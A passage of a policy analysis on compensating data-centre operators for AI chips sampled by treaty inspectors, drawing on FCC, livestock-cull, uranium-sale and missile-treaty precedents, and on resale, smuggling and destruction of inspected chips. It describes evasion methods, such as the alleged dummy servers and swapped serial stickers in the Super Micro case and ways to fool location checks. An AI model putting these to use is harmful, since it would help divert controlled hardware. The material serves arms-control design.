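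The FCC's invoice checks have kept fraud and error low. By late May 2026 the agency had received 57,743 claims and approved about $1.49 billion, and it classed less than 0.1% of payments as improper. Reviews took about two weeks on average in early 2026, so a payer can check invoices closely and still pay an operator within a month.

Congress provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020, but the approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion. The FCC could at first promise companies only about 39.5% of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Congress did not let the agency borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, and the FCC drew the loan in March 2025. It repaid the Treasury in September 2026 from an auction of radio frequencies that had raised $3.57 billion.

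A similar shortfall would hurt a small data-centre operator badly. Suppose inspectors kept 290 H100s, worth $27,500 each, from a fleet of 5,000. Full payment would be about $8 million. At 39.5%, the operator would get $3.2 million and would have to find the other $4.8 million or run a smaller fleet, perhaps for years. Congress had ordered the removal before it knew how much it would cost. Agreeing on an annual number of chips, as proposed earlier, would protect a treaty fund from the same mistake.

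Full funding did not get the work finished quickly either. Most companies had until 8 May 2026 to finish, but by mid-June they had certified completion of only 53 of the 126 main projects. That was up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). About 35% of the companies that sent the latest progress reports had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Some had also seen prices rise since they filed their estimates. Operators of AI chips would face the same difficulty replacing equipment, which is a reason to keep a replacement pool.

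In May 2026 the FCC also proposed a $14,000 fine against Stealth Communications Services for denying inspectors access to two premises. A fine that small would not worry an AI developer, because it is about half the price of one chip. Having to repay the whole subsidy is a more serious threat, but it works only against owners that have already received money.

### Farm animals and the incentive to report

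Governments have long paid owners for healthy property that officials destroy as a precaution. When an infectious disease reaches a farm, officials often kill every animal there, including those without symptoms, and sometimes the animals on neighbouring farms. Because officials rely on farmers to report the first signs, the payment has to be high enough to encourage reporting but not so high that farmers profit from an infection.

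The date used to calculate payment matters as much as the price. The US Department of Agriculture pays market value for live birds that it orders destroyed because of avian influenza, but nothing for birds already killed by the disease. A farmer who reports on the first day is therefore paid for more birds than one who waits. England had a similar rule, but farmers who reported promptly still lost money when culls were slow, because their birds died before the cullers arrived. In October 2022 the government began to calculate payment from the planned start of the cull. Payment for chips should likewise depend on the date of the draw, so that the operator doesn't lose money if the verifier's courier or laboratory is slow.

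Low payments encourage concealment. In its first avian influenza outbreaks in 2003 and 2004, Vietnam paid farmers a small fraction of the market price and later raised the rate. In 2006 the World Bank advised paying at least half the market price and never more than the full price. Much of the evidence that low payments lead to concealment comes from observers' accounts, because farmers who hide sick birds do not appear in official figures.

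High payments can cause different problems. The economists Fred Kuchler and Shannon Hamm found in *Animal Disease Incidence and Indemnity Eradication Programs* (2000) that farmers in the US programme against scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, turned in more infected sheep when the payment rose relative to the market price. The farmers may have looked harder for the disease, as the government wanted, or taken less care to prevent it.

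Britain overpaid farmers for slaughtered livestock during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. The government offered standard rates above recent market prices so that farmers would agree to quick slaughter without waiting for a valuer. Owners of better animals could still ask for an individual valuation, so the standard rates became a minimum, and valuations climbed during the epidemic. Compensation came to more than £1 billion. Every owner of the same chip model should get the same published price, with no option to argue for more.

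England later tried this with cattle that had tuberculosis. From 2006 it paid an average market price for each category of animal. Partridge Farms argued that the averages paid too little to owners of high-value dairy cattle like itself. It won in the High Court in 2008, but the Court of Appeal overturned the judgment the following year. Averages are fairer for chips than for cows, because two working H100s with the same memory do nearly the same work.

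Governments have also tied payments to precautions. Some US poultry farms had several outbreaks of avian influenza and received compensation for each one. Since December 2024, to be eligible for payment again, farms that have had an outbreak have had to pass a Department of Agriculture biosecurity audit before restocking. A chip scheme could similarly pay only operators who had kept their registry entries up to date.

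The comparison with disease reporting is limited, because farmers volunteer that their animals are sick, whereas nobody expects operators to report their own tampering. Operators do volunteer the existence of their chips, and the registry depends on that. Farmers also gain from a cull if it stops the disease from spreading to other farms in the region, while operators gain only indirectly, if the agreement also restrains their competitors.

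### Buying weapons uranium and selling it as fuel

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Russia diluted the uranium to the strength that power stations use. USEC, a US government company that was privatised in 1998, bought the diluted uranium and sold it to electricity companies. The deal was worth about $12 billion at the original prices, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

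The programme worked because the material had a ready market once it was harmless. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by USEC's successor Centrus Energy, describes an $8 billion programme completed in December 2013 "at no cost to taxpayers". The $8 billion covers enrichment but not the raw uranium. The claim about taxpayers is slightly overstated, because GAO records that USEC, while still owned by the government, paid about $157 million for raw uranium that the Department of Energy then took over. The government had also spent $44 million on monitoring by about 1999.

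The programme still fell behind. Russia interrupted deliveries several times, mostly over money, and by the end of 1999 it had diluted about 19 tonnes less than the 94 tonnes in the contract. Under a 1996 US law, Russia no longer got cash for the raw uranium contained in the fuel and instead received an equal amount of raw uranium to sell itself. But trade restrictions limited Russian sales in the United States and Europe, and the market price fell below the minimum that Russia would accept. Russia stopped shipping until the two governments found a solution in March 1999.

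*Looking Back*, an account by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, describes the programme as close to collapse at that point. An operator that received a replacement chip it could not lawfully import or use would be in much the same position as Russia was with its uranium. The standing export licence proposed earlier therefore has to be in place before the first inspection.

In May 2000 Russia halted uranium shipments because a Swiss company was suing it in the United States, and a court might have seized the uranium or the payments for it. President Clinton had to issue an executive order to protect both. A treaty fund for chips would need the same protection, or creditors of a government or an operator could seize the compensation.

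The privatised USEC also had to satisfy shareholders. In 1999 it considered giving up its role unless the government paid it $200 million, because falling prices had cut its profit. It stayed without the money, but the government had no plan for replacing it. A private broker hired to run a replacement pool or sell used chips would have the same conflict of interest, so whoever hires one should name a substitute in advance.

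Critics in Russia said the price was a tenth of what the uranium was worth, and in 1999 nationalist members of parliament tried to end the agreement. They failed, partly because Russia badly needed the money. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's total revenue at up to $17 billion.

Russia willingly sold material it no longer needed, whereas an operator loses chips it is still using, at a time it did not choose. Buyers could also measure exactly what was in the uranium once Russia had diluted it, but no similar process can remove an implant from a chip.

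### Owners who fear the inspector

In most of these regimes, owners have little to fear from the people who handle their property. Farmers do not expect vets to sabotage their next herd, and importers do not put the FDA's samples back on sale. The two weapons treaties and the uranium sale are exceptions, and all three addressed the owner's fear mainly by limiting what inspectors could do.

Under the IAEA model, a state can reject any individual inspector, although repeated refusals go to the agency's governing board. The *General Provisions* of the US chemical weapons act go further. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection, and the owner decides whether its own staff or the inspectors take a sample. No sample may leave the United States for analysis. The president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds and must report to Congress every year on possible espionage by inspectors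 and on companies' costs.

If a chip treaty copied the ban on sending samples abroad, it would rule out Shavit's plan to ship chips to neutral sites, and other states would demand the same exemption. The ban would still allow a laboratory on the owner's territory, with both sides watching.

Russia insisted on diluting the uranium at its own plants because the exact composition was classified. US inspectors, and later remote instruments, measured the flow and enrichment in three pipes, two carrying material in and one carrying the product out. The Americans could confirm that Russia was diluting highly enriched uranium, but GAO noted that they had no access to the places where Russia dismantled its warheads, so they could not be sure that the uranium had come from weapons. If an operator destroyed or tested its own chips under similar limits, a verifier would have similar doubts.

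*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* expects chip users to worry about spies and saboteurs, but argues that secure inspection methods could reduce those worries to a level that states accepted for nuclear sites. That is plausible for inspectors who visit and leave, but less convincing for a chip that is taken away and returned, because nuclear inspectors do not normally take a working part out of a reactor, examine it out of the owner's sight and hand it back for use.

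None of the regimes pays an owner for lost trust in property that still works. The closest provision is the chemical weapons act's rule on leaked secrets. Under the U.S. Code, once an owner produces enough evidence to make a leak by an inspector plausible, the government must disprove it. The court can consider whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The same rule would not work for implants, because the government might have to delayer a returned chip to prove it clean, which would destroy the chip and leave the government owing the operator for it anyway.

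A simpler rule would let the operator surrender a chip within, say, ten days of its return, for the agreed second-hand price or an equivalent replacement, without having to prove anything. The Huawei programme is a precedent for paying on suspicion alone, although in that case the government had the suspicion. An operator that trusted its chip would gain nothing by surrendering it at the market price. If a verifier took 771 H100s a year from a fleet of 100,000 and the operator surrendered every one, the annual cost would be about $21 million, before subtracting any money the payer recovered from the chips.

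## What happens if inspected chips are resold?

Whoever pays an operator for a surrendered chip can recover part of the money by reselling it. Selling a few thousand chips a year wouldn't affect market prices, but the chips would sell at a discount because buyers, like the operator, couldn't rule out an implant. The greater danger is that resold chips could disappear from the chip registry. If governments set a low limit on training runs, two missing chips in every thousand could be enough for a forbidden run. It is therefore safest to use the chips where inspectors can monitor them.

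No verifier has yet sold an inspected AI chip, so the discounts and leaks below are estimated from ordinary used-chip prices and evidence about smuggling.

### Who trades used AI chips

Most second-hand AI chips come from the largest cloud companies, which replace them as new generations arrive, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. Other sellers include companies that close AI projects and Bitcoin miners who bought GPUs for AI work and now want to leave the AI business. Disposal firms buy the chips in bulk, test them, erase any data and resell them. Specialist resellers refurbish whole servers and may offer a warranty.

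The main buyers of used chips are neoclouds, which can charge less for computing if their hardware costs less. Smaller companies, research institutes and firms in regions where new chips are hard to get also buy them. Some of these chips have hardly been used. Barkr found that the Blackwell chips reaching this market in early 2026 came mainly from cancelled orders and short leases.

AI chips have no central exchange with public prices. *The market behind AI hardware*, the website of the trading venue Stoa, describes buyers and sellers who rely on private quotes and out-of-date lists, with prices that vary by region, quantity, condition and urgency. On the marketplace that opened in July, buyers submit a request and the company matches them with a supplier, according to SiliconANGLE.

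Figures for the size of the second-hand GPU market are scarce and rough. Standard Mobile Company, a reseller, estimates that AI upgrades will add $4.2 billion of GPUs to it in 2025 and 2026. The market should grow a lot. Philpot estimates that the largest cloud companies spend more than $300 billion a year on GPUs at an average price of about $35,000, which implies that they buy more than eight million chips a year. He expects chips to reach the second-hand market on that scale between 2028 and 2030.

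### Would inspected chips lower prices?

If the $4.2 billion were spread evenly over the two years, the market would be worth $2.1 billion a year. Under Shavit's formula, a verifier would take 771 H100s each year from a fleet of 100,000. At $27,500 each, they would be worth $21 million, or 1% of the yearly market. A worldwide search for training runs the size of Grok 4 would add about 3,100 chips, worth 4% of the yearly market. A search for runs of 10^26 operations would add 12,000 chips, worth 16%. A search for runs of 10^25 operations would add 154,000 chips, worth about as much as the reseller's estimate for both years.

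Even these shares overstate the effect, because operators have to replace every inspected chip that is resold. If an operator buys a used replacement, the number of chips for sale stays the same. Operators want replacements that no inspector has touched, so untouched chips might become slightly more expensive and inspected ones cheaper. If the payer supplies new chips instead, total supply rises, but 12,000 chips are only 0.06% of a world stock of 20 million.

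Prices for used chips also move a lot without any inspections. Barkr's index of resale prices rose by 7.65% in March 2026 alone. Nobody could pick out the effect of a few thousand inspected chips among changes of that size.

How the chips are sold probably matters more than how many are sold each year. In October, a reseller listed 9,600 A100s on eBay as a single lot of 300 racks (Tom's Hardware, *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*), and there was no confirmed buyer. A verifier should sell its chips in batches of a few hundred.

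Resold chips might also find few buyers. In December 2025 Princeton CITP argued that anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that are selling. If those companies all have too many chips at once, nobody is left to buy the surplus. But demand was strong in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers were renewing H100 rental contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028.

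Almost any working chip can be sold during a shortage, but in a glut inspected chips would be the first to go unsold, because buyers could choose others. A compensation fund should therefore raise enough money to cover its payments without relying on resale income.

### Why buyers would pay less

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why used cars sell for less than their condition seems to justify. Sellers know whether a car is a "lemon" (a bad car) but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, and buyers then offer even less. In the worst case, this repeats until only lemons are left.

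A buyer of an inspected chip has a similar problem with implants. Suppose an untouched chip is worth $27,500, and the buyer puts the chance of an implant at p and the loss it would cause at L. The most the buyer should pay is:

price = $27,500 − p × L

A university that would lose $1 million from a break-in should offer $26,500 for a resold chip if it puts the chance of a break-in at one in a thousand, and $17,500 if it puts the chance at one in a hundred. An AI developer that would lose $1 billion should offer nothing once the chance passes about 3 in 100,000, the same threshold at which an operator should scrap its own returned chip.

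Unlike the owner of a used car, who knows its faults, the operator that gives up an inspected chip knows no more than the buyer about whether it contains an implant. Only the inspecting state could know, and a state that had planted one would deny it. Akerlof saw guarantees as a partial remedy, because a seller who knows that a car is good can afford to guarantee it. A chip reseller can guarantee that a chip will run for a year, but has no basis for guaranteeing that it contains no implant.

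Operators do know which of their chips are worn. Suppose that, under the surrender rule proposed earlier, an operator gets back 100 chips, of which 80 are sound and worth $27,500 each, and 20 are worn and worth $15,000 each. The operator will be tempted to keep the sound chips and surrender the worn ones. The payer would then pay $250,000 more than the surrendered chips are worth. Buyers would soon learn that surrendered chips tend to be worn, and would lower their offers for all of them. The simplest remedy is to make the operator surrender either every working chip from a draw or none of them.

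Testing can recover the part of the discount that comes from wear. Philpot reports that refurbished H100s, tested and certified by a specialist, sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones. Compute Exchange (2026), the company behind the July marketplace, uses an independent test that lets buyers check a GPU's condition before they pay. But these tests measure speed and reliability, and a well-made implant would affect neither until someone used it.

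We can only guess how large a discount suspicious buyers would want on inspected chips. If the chips sold for 30% less than others, a payer that had compensated an operator for 771 H100s would get back about $14.8 million of the $21.2 million it had paid. At half price it would get back $10.6 million. Chips whose packages a laboratory had opened would sell for even less, because they would have lost their seals and probably their warranties.

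### Buyers who cannot judge the risk

The buyers who would pay most for an inspected chip have the least to lose from an implant. Barkr describes the present buyers of A100s as universities, regional cloud companies and firms running models that need little memory. Many of them work with public data and models that anyone can download. A spy would also have less reason to watch them than to watch a leading AI developer, so a chip that would be dangerous in that developer's data centre may be fairly harmless in theirs.

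A small cloud company is a more worrying buyer because it rents its chips to customers, and an implant would expose the customers' data rather than its own. The price it offers will reflect its own expected loss, which may be no more than some damage to its reputation. Its customers would bear most of the risk and have no way of knowing that they were using an inspected chip. A hospital that rented one for a week would be in a worse position than the operator that had refused to take it back, because the operator knew the chip's history.

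Disclosure would solve part of this. The registry could mark each chip that had left its owner's control, and the seller could make every later owner promise to tell renters. A renter could then use attestation to identify the chip and look it up in the registry. The mark would lower the resale price, so the treaty has reason to require it even if the seller objects. Disclosure can't help buyers who don't understand the warning, so sales to hospitals, banks, and companies that rent to them should probably be prohibited.

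A sale could also expose the first owner's data. Even after the operator removes the storage drives, whole trays and servers contain other parts that keep data. For example, the small controller that lets staff manage a server remotely may hold passwords and network addresses. Philpot notes that established disposal firms certify that they erase data, which addresses the risk in ordinary cases.

A chip built to Shavit's design would also hold fingerprints of the models that had run on it. Someone with a stolen copy of a model could use its fingerprint to confirm that the copy was genuine, although the fingerprint doesn't reveal the model itself. The verifier should copy the fingerprints it needs as evidence, then erase them from the chip in front of the operator before the chip goes on sale. The registry should show buyers that inspectors have handled a chip but not who previously owned it,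 because competitors could use a list of past owners to estimate the size of each other's fleets.

### If the verifier does the selling

A verifier that resells the chips it takes can profit from inspections if someone else pays the operators. If the verifier itself pays $27,500 for each surrendered chip and resells it for $19,250, it loses $8,250 and has a reason to take fewer. If a treaty fund pays the $27,500 and the verifier keeps the sale price, the verifier gains $19,250 per surrendered chip. It then has a reason to draw larger samples and to handle chips in ways that make owners nervous. It also has a reason to leave packages unopened, even when opening one would reveal more, because opened chips sell for less. All the proceeds should therefore go to the fund.

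The verifier's conflict of interest goes beyond money. If it chose the buyers, it could put an implant in a chip and direct that chip to a target, such as a university that does defence research. It would also have to tell buyers whether the chips were clean. If it said they were, it would be vouching for its own conduct, and if it expressed doubt, it would lower the price.

An independent broker should therefore run the sales for a flat fee rather than a share of the price. Buyers would apply for a type of chip and the broker would assign chips at random, so nobody at the verifier could know in advance where a particular chip would go. If one of 50 approved buyers were the target, a single altered chip would have a 2% chance of reaching it. Random assignment would therefore be a fairly strong deterrent against targeted spying, but it would not protect against an implant meant to disable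 chips wherever they are.

### How many resold chips could disappear?

The registry depends on an accurate record of each chip's current owner, and every resale could make that record wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already brought chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

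Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first adds up the allegedly smuggled chips in indictments and press investigations. The cases range from six A100s linked to a college student to about 80,000 GPUs in the Super Micro case, and total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusted for possibly false allegations and for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, and got about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each one sells, which gives about 700,000. The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, and the assumption about undetected smuggling matters most.

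Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower but within the same range. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Dealers in China can sell the chips fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. Epoch AI notes that resale prices there may be 1.5 to 2 times what the server makers charge. A discount on inspected chips would make smuggling more profitable. If an H100 sold in China for $45,000, a smuggler would make $17,500 before other costs on an ordinary used chip bought for $27,500, and $25,750 on an inspected one bought for $19,250. The smuggler would have no reason to tell the buyer about the inspection.

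The extra supply would be small compared with existing smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, so 771 more would add 0.3%. But an agreement on AI would be meant to close the other smuggling routes, and whether leaks from resale mattered would then depend on the limit the agreement set. The table assumes a world stock of 20 million H100s and that every sampled chip is resold.

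| Size of run the rules forbid | Chips sampled worldwide each year | H100s needed to finish one run in a year | Share of a year's resold chips that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^25 operations | 154,000 | 314 | 0.2% |
| About 10^26 operations | 12,000 | 4,000 | 33% |
| 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) | 3,100 | 15,900 | All of them, for more than five years |

Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken 3% of the world's computing power to China. If resold chips leaked at the same rate, about 4,600 would disappear each year under the lowest limit, enough for 14 hidden runs. Under the middle limit, about 360 would disappear, less than a tenth of what one run needs. Open resale is therefore tolerable if the rules cover only the very largest runs, but it would defeat the rules' purpose if they also cover small ones.

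Inspectors would struggle to find the missing chips afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 314 chips, or even 4,000, would be well below that size.

### The Super Micro case

The best-documented example of alleged chip diversion after a sale is the case against three men linked to Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. Prosecutors allege that a logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and that they went to China. At least $510 million worth were allegedly sent there in a few weeks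 in April and May 2025.

Prosecutors say the defendants filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies, to satisfy auditors. Some were in a rented warehouse during an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Later, before the US Commerce Department carried out an inspection, a broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the pair doing this.

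That broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. His trial was due to start on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, which also reported that the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Singapore has opened its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

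The buyer in this case was a declared company with its paperwork in order, and the goods were new servers from a well-known maker with a compliance team. Inspected chips resold in small lots through brokers would be harder to track. A dummy server can carry the right sticker but can't switch on, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and that its labels show no signs of tampering. Requiring attestation from powered-on chips would have exposed the dummies at once.

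### What export law asks of sellers and buyers

US export law already covers resold chips, including those outside the United States. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the rules BIS enforces require a licence to send an advanced chip to China or Hong Kong, whether from the United States or from a third country. Foreign firms that resell the chips must also follow these rules, because "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine them on its own authority, but the Justice Department has to indict and extradite someone to put them in prison.

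The duty weakens with each sale. NVIDIA and the server makers are not liable for what a later reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. They can have knowledge even if the reseller has not admitted its intent. A "red flag", such as an order much larger than the buyer could need or equipment unsuited to the declared site, obliges the seller to ask questions. Sellers may not protect themselves by telling their staff to avoid the subject.

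These rules are hard to enforce at the end of the supply chain where inspected chips would be sold. Avellar and Grunewald, citing Grunewald's earlier account *How banned AI chips end up in China*, describe a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, that supply a network of small resellers around the world. Following every chip through that network would mean reading the records of companies in many countries, some of which would refuse. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reaches a similar conclusion and asks for stricter and more consistent checks on intermediaries.

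Chips also reach Chinese users without a long chain of dealers. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes for restricted NVIDIA chips, including direct purchase by universities and research institutions. A rule that approved buyers by type, such as universities, would therefore need to check each buyer.

NVIDIA told CRN that it gives no service or support to systems with diverted chips (*Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). This would deter buyers of inspected chips less, because those chips might have no warranty to lose.

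A verifier that sold chips would have the same duties as any other seller. If a US consulate in Malaysia took in a chip and sold it locally, US export rules would still apply, because they also cover transfers within a foreign country. An international body might claim immunity from those rules, so a treaty should require it, or the broker it hires, to follow them anyway.

### Selling only to registered buyers

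The least demanding condition is that buyers agree to keep the chip on the registry, report any further sale and accept random checks. This suits a domestic scheme, where a regulator can visit and fine the buyer.

Checks would work well against a buyer that diverted all its chips, because a request to see any one of them would expose it. If it diverted 30 out of 300, the verifier would have to ask for 28 to have a 95% chance of finding a missing one. These checks need only a serial number and attestation, so the buyer could take the chips back right after the check.

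A deposit would make the promise more credible, but a large one would drive honest buyers away. In the example above, the deposit would have to be $25,750 a chip to remove the smuggler's margin. The buyer would then pay $45,000 up front, when a chip without a history costs $27,500, and would get the deposit back when the chip was retired. A bond from an insurer would tie up less of the buyer's money.

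Location checks would cost less. Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which trusted servers at known places send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Researchers have tried a rough version on H100s, and NVIDIA is building a version too. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A buyer could cheat with very fast private links or by taking over one of the trusted servers, and the method doesn't work while a chip is in a box. But the terms of sale could require the buyer to produce, on request, any chip that hasn't answered for a week.

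### Selling with the fast links disabled

Large training runs need chips that exchange data very quickly. Disabling a chip's fast links before resale should therefore make it less useful for a forbidden run, though it can still run smaller models alone. Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include restrictions of this general kind.

Experience suggests that slower links make training harder without preventing it. NVIDIA sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was competitive with the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Removing the links altogether is more drastic, but a determined buyer could still connect the chips through ordinary network equipment and accept slower training.

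The change would also have to be permanent, which means altering the hardware, because a buyer could reverse a change made in firmware. Altering the hardware is another opportunity to add an implant, so the maker would be a better choice for the job than the verifier. The altered chips would be worth much less, because buyers want whole eight-chip servers and a chip that can't work with its neighbours is only suitable for small jobs. Makers could design future chips with a link that they can permanently disable. In *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) quotes a similar idea from Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck, who argues that operators should plan the next life of AI hardware before they first install it.

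### Sending the chip back to its maker

Only the maker can address both suspicion and wear. It has the design and test procedures, and it can compare an X-ray of the chip with its own reference images. It could install fresh firmware, replace the circuit board around the chip, revoke a key that someone might have copied and, on designs that allow it, issue a new one. It could then sell the chip as refurbished with a new warranty. An operator that trusts NVIDIA to make its chips has little reason to distrust one that NVIDIA has refurbished.

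The maker could not fully rule out tampering within the silicon without destroying the chip, but it would be well placed to notice a swapped chip or an altered board, which are more likely.

Chip makers may not want to rebuild inspected chips, because a rebuilt H100 competes with new chips that earn them far more. A payer would therefore need to offer them a fee, or the treaty would need to make rebuilding a condition of selling chips to its members. A maker might also declare too many chips beyond repair, which would help its sales of new ones. A Chinese operator that feared the US government might not trust an American company's assurance that a rebuilt chip was safe, even though it accepted the same company's word when it bought the chip.

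### Keeping the chips under watch

Inspected chips are well suited to the trusted cluster, where the verifier needs accelerators to repeat parts of an operator's work. They are the same models that the operator uses, which makes it easier to reproduce its results exactly, and their doubtful history matters less in a sealed room. Cankaya's method, described earlier, keeps even a compromised accelerator from faking a match. The operator might still worry that an implant would store parts of its AI model, which would then leave the room with the chip. To prevent this, no chip that enters the room leaves it in working order.

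The cluster would need few chips because it checks only a small sample of the operator's work. A year of inspections at one large fleet might supply several times as many chips as the cluster needs, so it can use the first few hundred but not a continuing supply.

A fund could put the remaining chips in one or two data centres that inspectors already watch, and rent out the computing power instead of selling the hardware. The chips would stay on the registry and nobody could ship them abroad. Customers would know they were using inspected chips and could limit themselves to public data and open models. At $2.74 an hour and 80% use, 771 H100s would bring in $14.8 million a year, about as much as selling them once at a 30% discount. If running costs came to $2 an hour, about $4 million a year would be left. The fund would have to operate a data centre, find power for it and bear the loss if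 rents fell. That is a lot for a body that exists to pay compensation, though it could hire a cloud company to do it.

Public researchers would be good customers for that data centre, because universities often can't afford enough AI chips and much of their work uses data that they intend to publish anyway. Giving them time on watched chips avoids the danger that C4ADS found in selling hardware to universities directly. Laboratories that search for implants could also practise on some inspected chips and use them to build up reference images. Those chips would not return to service, but each would make later inspections a little more reliable.

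## What happens if inspected chips are destroyed, and when is that worth the cost?

A destroyed chip cannot end up in a hidden data centre, and an implant in it cannot harm a later owner. But the payer loses the income from reselling it. At an illustrative resale price of $10,000 a chip, destroying a sample of 299 would forgo about $3 million. That is worth the cost if governments have set a low limit on training runs and closed the other smuggling routes. If the rules cover only the largest runs, or smugglers can easily get chips elsewhere, destroying working chips adds little safety.

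These benefits depend on destroying the right chip completely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require inspectors to oversee the destruction of AI chips and certify it, but leaves the method to a later annex. The best models for that annex are the rules the United States and the Soviet Union followed when destroying missiles.

### How the missile treaties did it

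Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) sets out the steps for destroying them. Just before the work began, an inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of items and could look inside the launch canisters. The owner's crews then burned or blew up the missile stages and crushed the front sections. They cut the launchers in two away from the assembly joints, so that nobody could bolt the halves back together. Afterwards, a representative of the owner and the head of the inspection team confirmed the result in writing.

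START I added an identity check, in which inspectors and their hosts together read the unique identifier of each mobile missile before its destruction, according to the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996). The missile counted towards the owner's limit until the procedure was complete. No procedure existed for some types, such as mobile missiles with a liquid-fuelled main engine, and neither side could eliminate these until a joint commission had agreed on a method, according to the treaty's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. A chip treaty would need a similar commission, because chipmakers bring out new designs every year or two.

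The INF rules worked for declared missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of developing and fielding a banned missile. Watching old missiles being destroyed could not prevent new ones from being developed. Similarly, inspectors would not find unregistered chips by watching registered ones being destroyed.

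Chips are also much easier to swap than missiles. One person can carry an accelerator, and two of the same model look identical. The INF protocol let the owner remove the nuclear warhead and guidance parts before inspectors checked the missile. A chip treaty could similarly let operators remove storage drives and cooling equipment, but the processor and memory would have to stay in place because a cheat would want to keep them.

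### Destroying a chip, step by step

Applied to chips, the missile rules suggest the following procedure:

1. **Match the serial number.** Both sides compare it with the registry and with the verifier's original request.
2. **Confirm that the chip is genuine.** Staff switch it on and request attestation. They have to do this first, because a crushed chip can't prove its identity.
3. **Save the evidence and erase the data.** The verifier copies any fingerprints it needs, and the operator watches staff erase the rest.
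4. **Keep the chip in sight.** Under the INF protocol, an inspector watched each rocket stage continuously from the final check until it had finished burning. A chip needs the same treatment between attestation and the shredder.
5. **Ruin the processor and every memory stack.** Cutting the circuit board or pulling the chip off it is not enough, because a workshop could mount the chip on another board. The machine has to break the silicon itself.
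6. **Sign a joint certificate.** A witness from each side confirms which chip went in and that no usable part came out.
7. **Update the registry.** The keeper marks the chip as destroyed, and the manufacturer revokes its key so that nobody can use the key to pass off another device as genuine.

The host could choose the machine used for destruction, as each country did under the INF Treaty, and run it on its own territory. That would satisfy states that do not let samples leave the country. Inspectors would need to examine the machine beforehand and the fragments afterwards.

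Most of the cost of shredding chips is the visit, so the verifier should destroy them in batches. If sending witnesses and hiring a shredder costs $30,000, that comes to about $100 a chip for 299 chips but $2,000 a chip for 15.

### Why an ordinary disposal certificate is not enough

Data centres already document the disposal of old equipment. The current US guideline is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Blancco, which sells data-erasure software, a disposal certificate should give the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the method used. The guideline also separates checking that an operation finished from checking that it worked. For chips, one witness could confirm that the shredder had run and another could search the fragments for intact silicon.

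But the guideline is meant to protect data. Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitization as making it infeasible to access the data on a device. An operator can often do that by erasing the data or its encryption key, which leaves the device working. An accurate certificate of data erasure could therefore describe a chip that can still train a model. The Huawei and ZTE programme's requirement to make equipment permanently inoperable is a better standard.

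### Staged destruction

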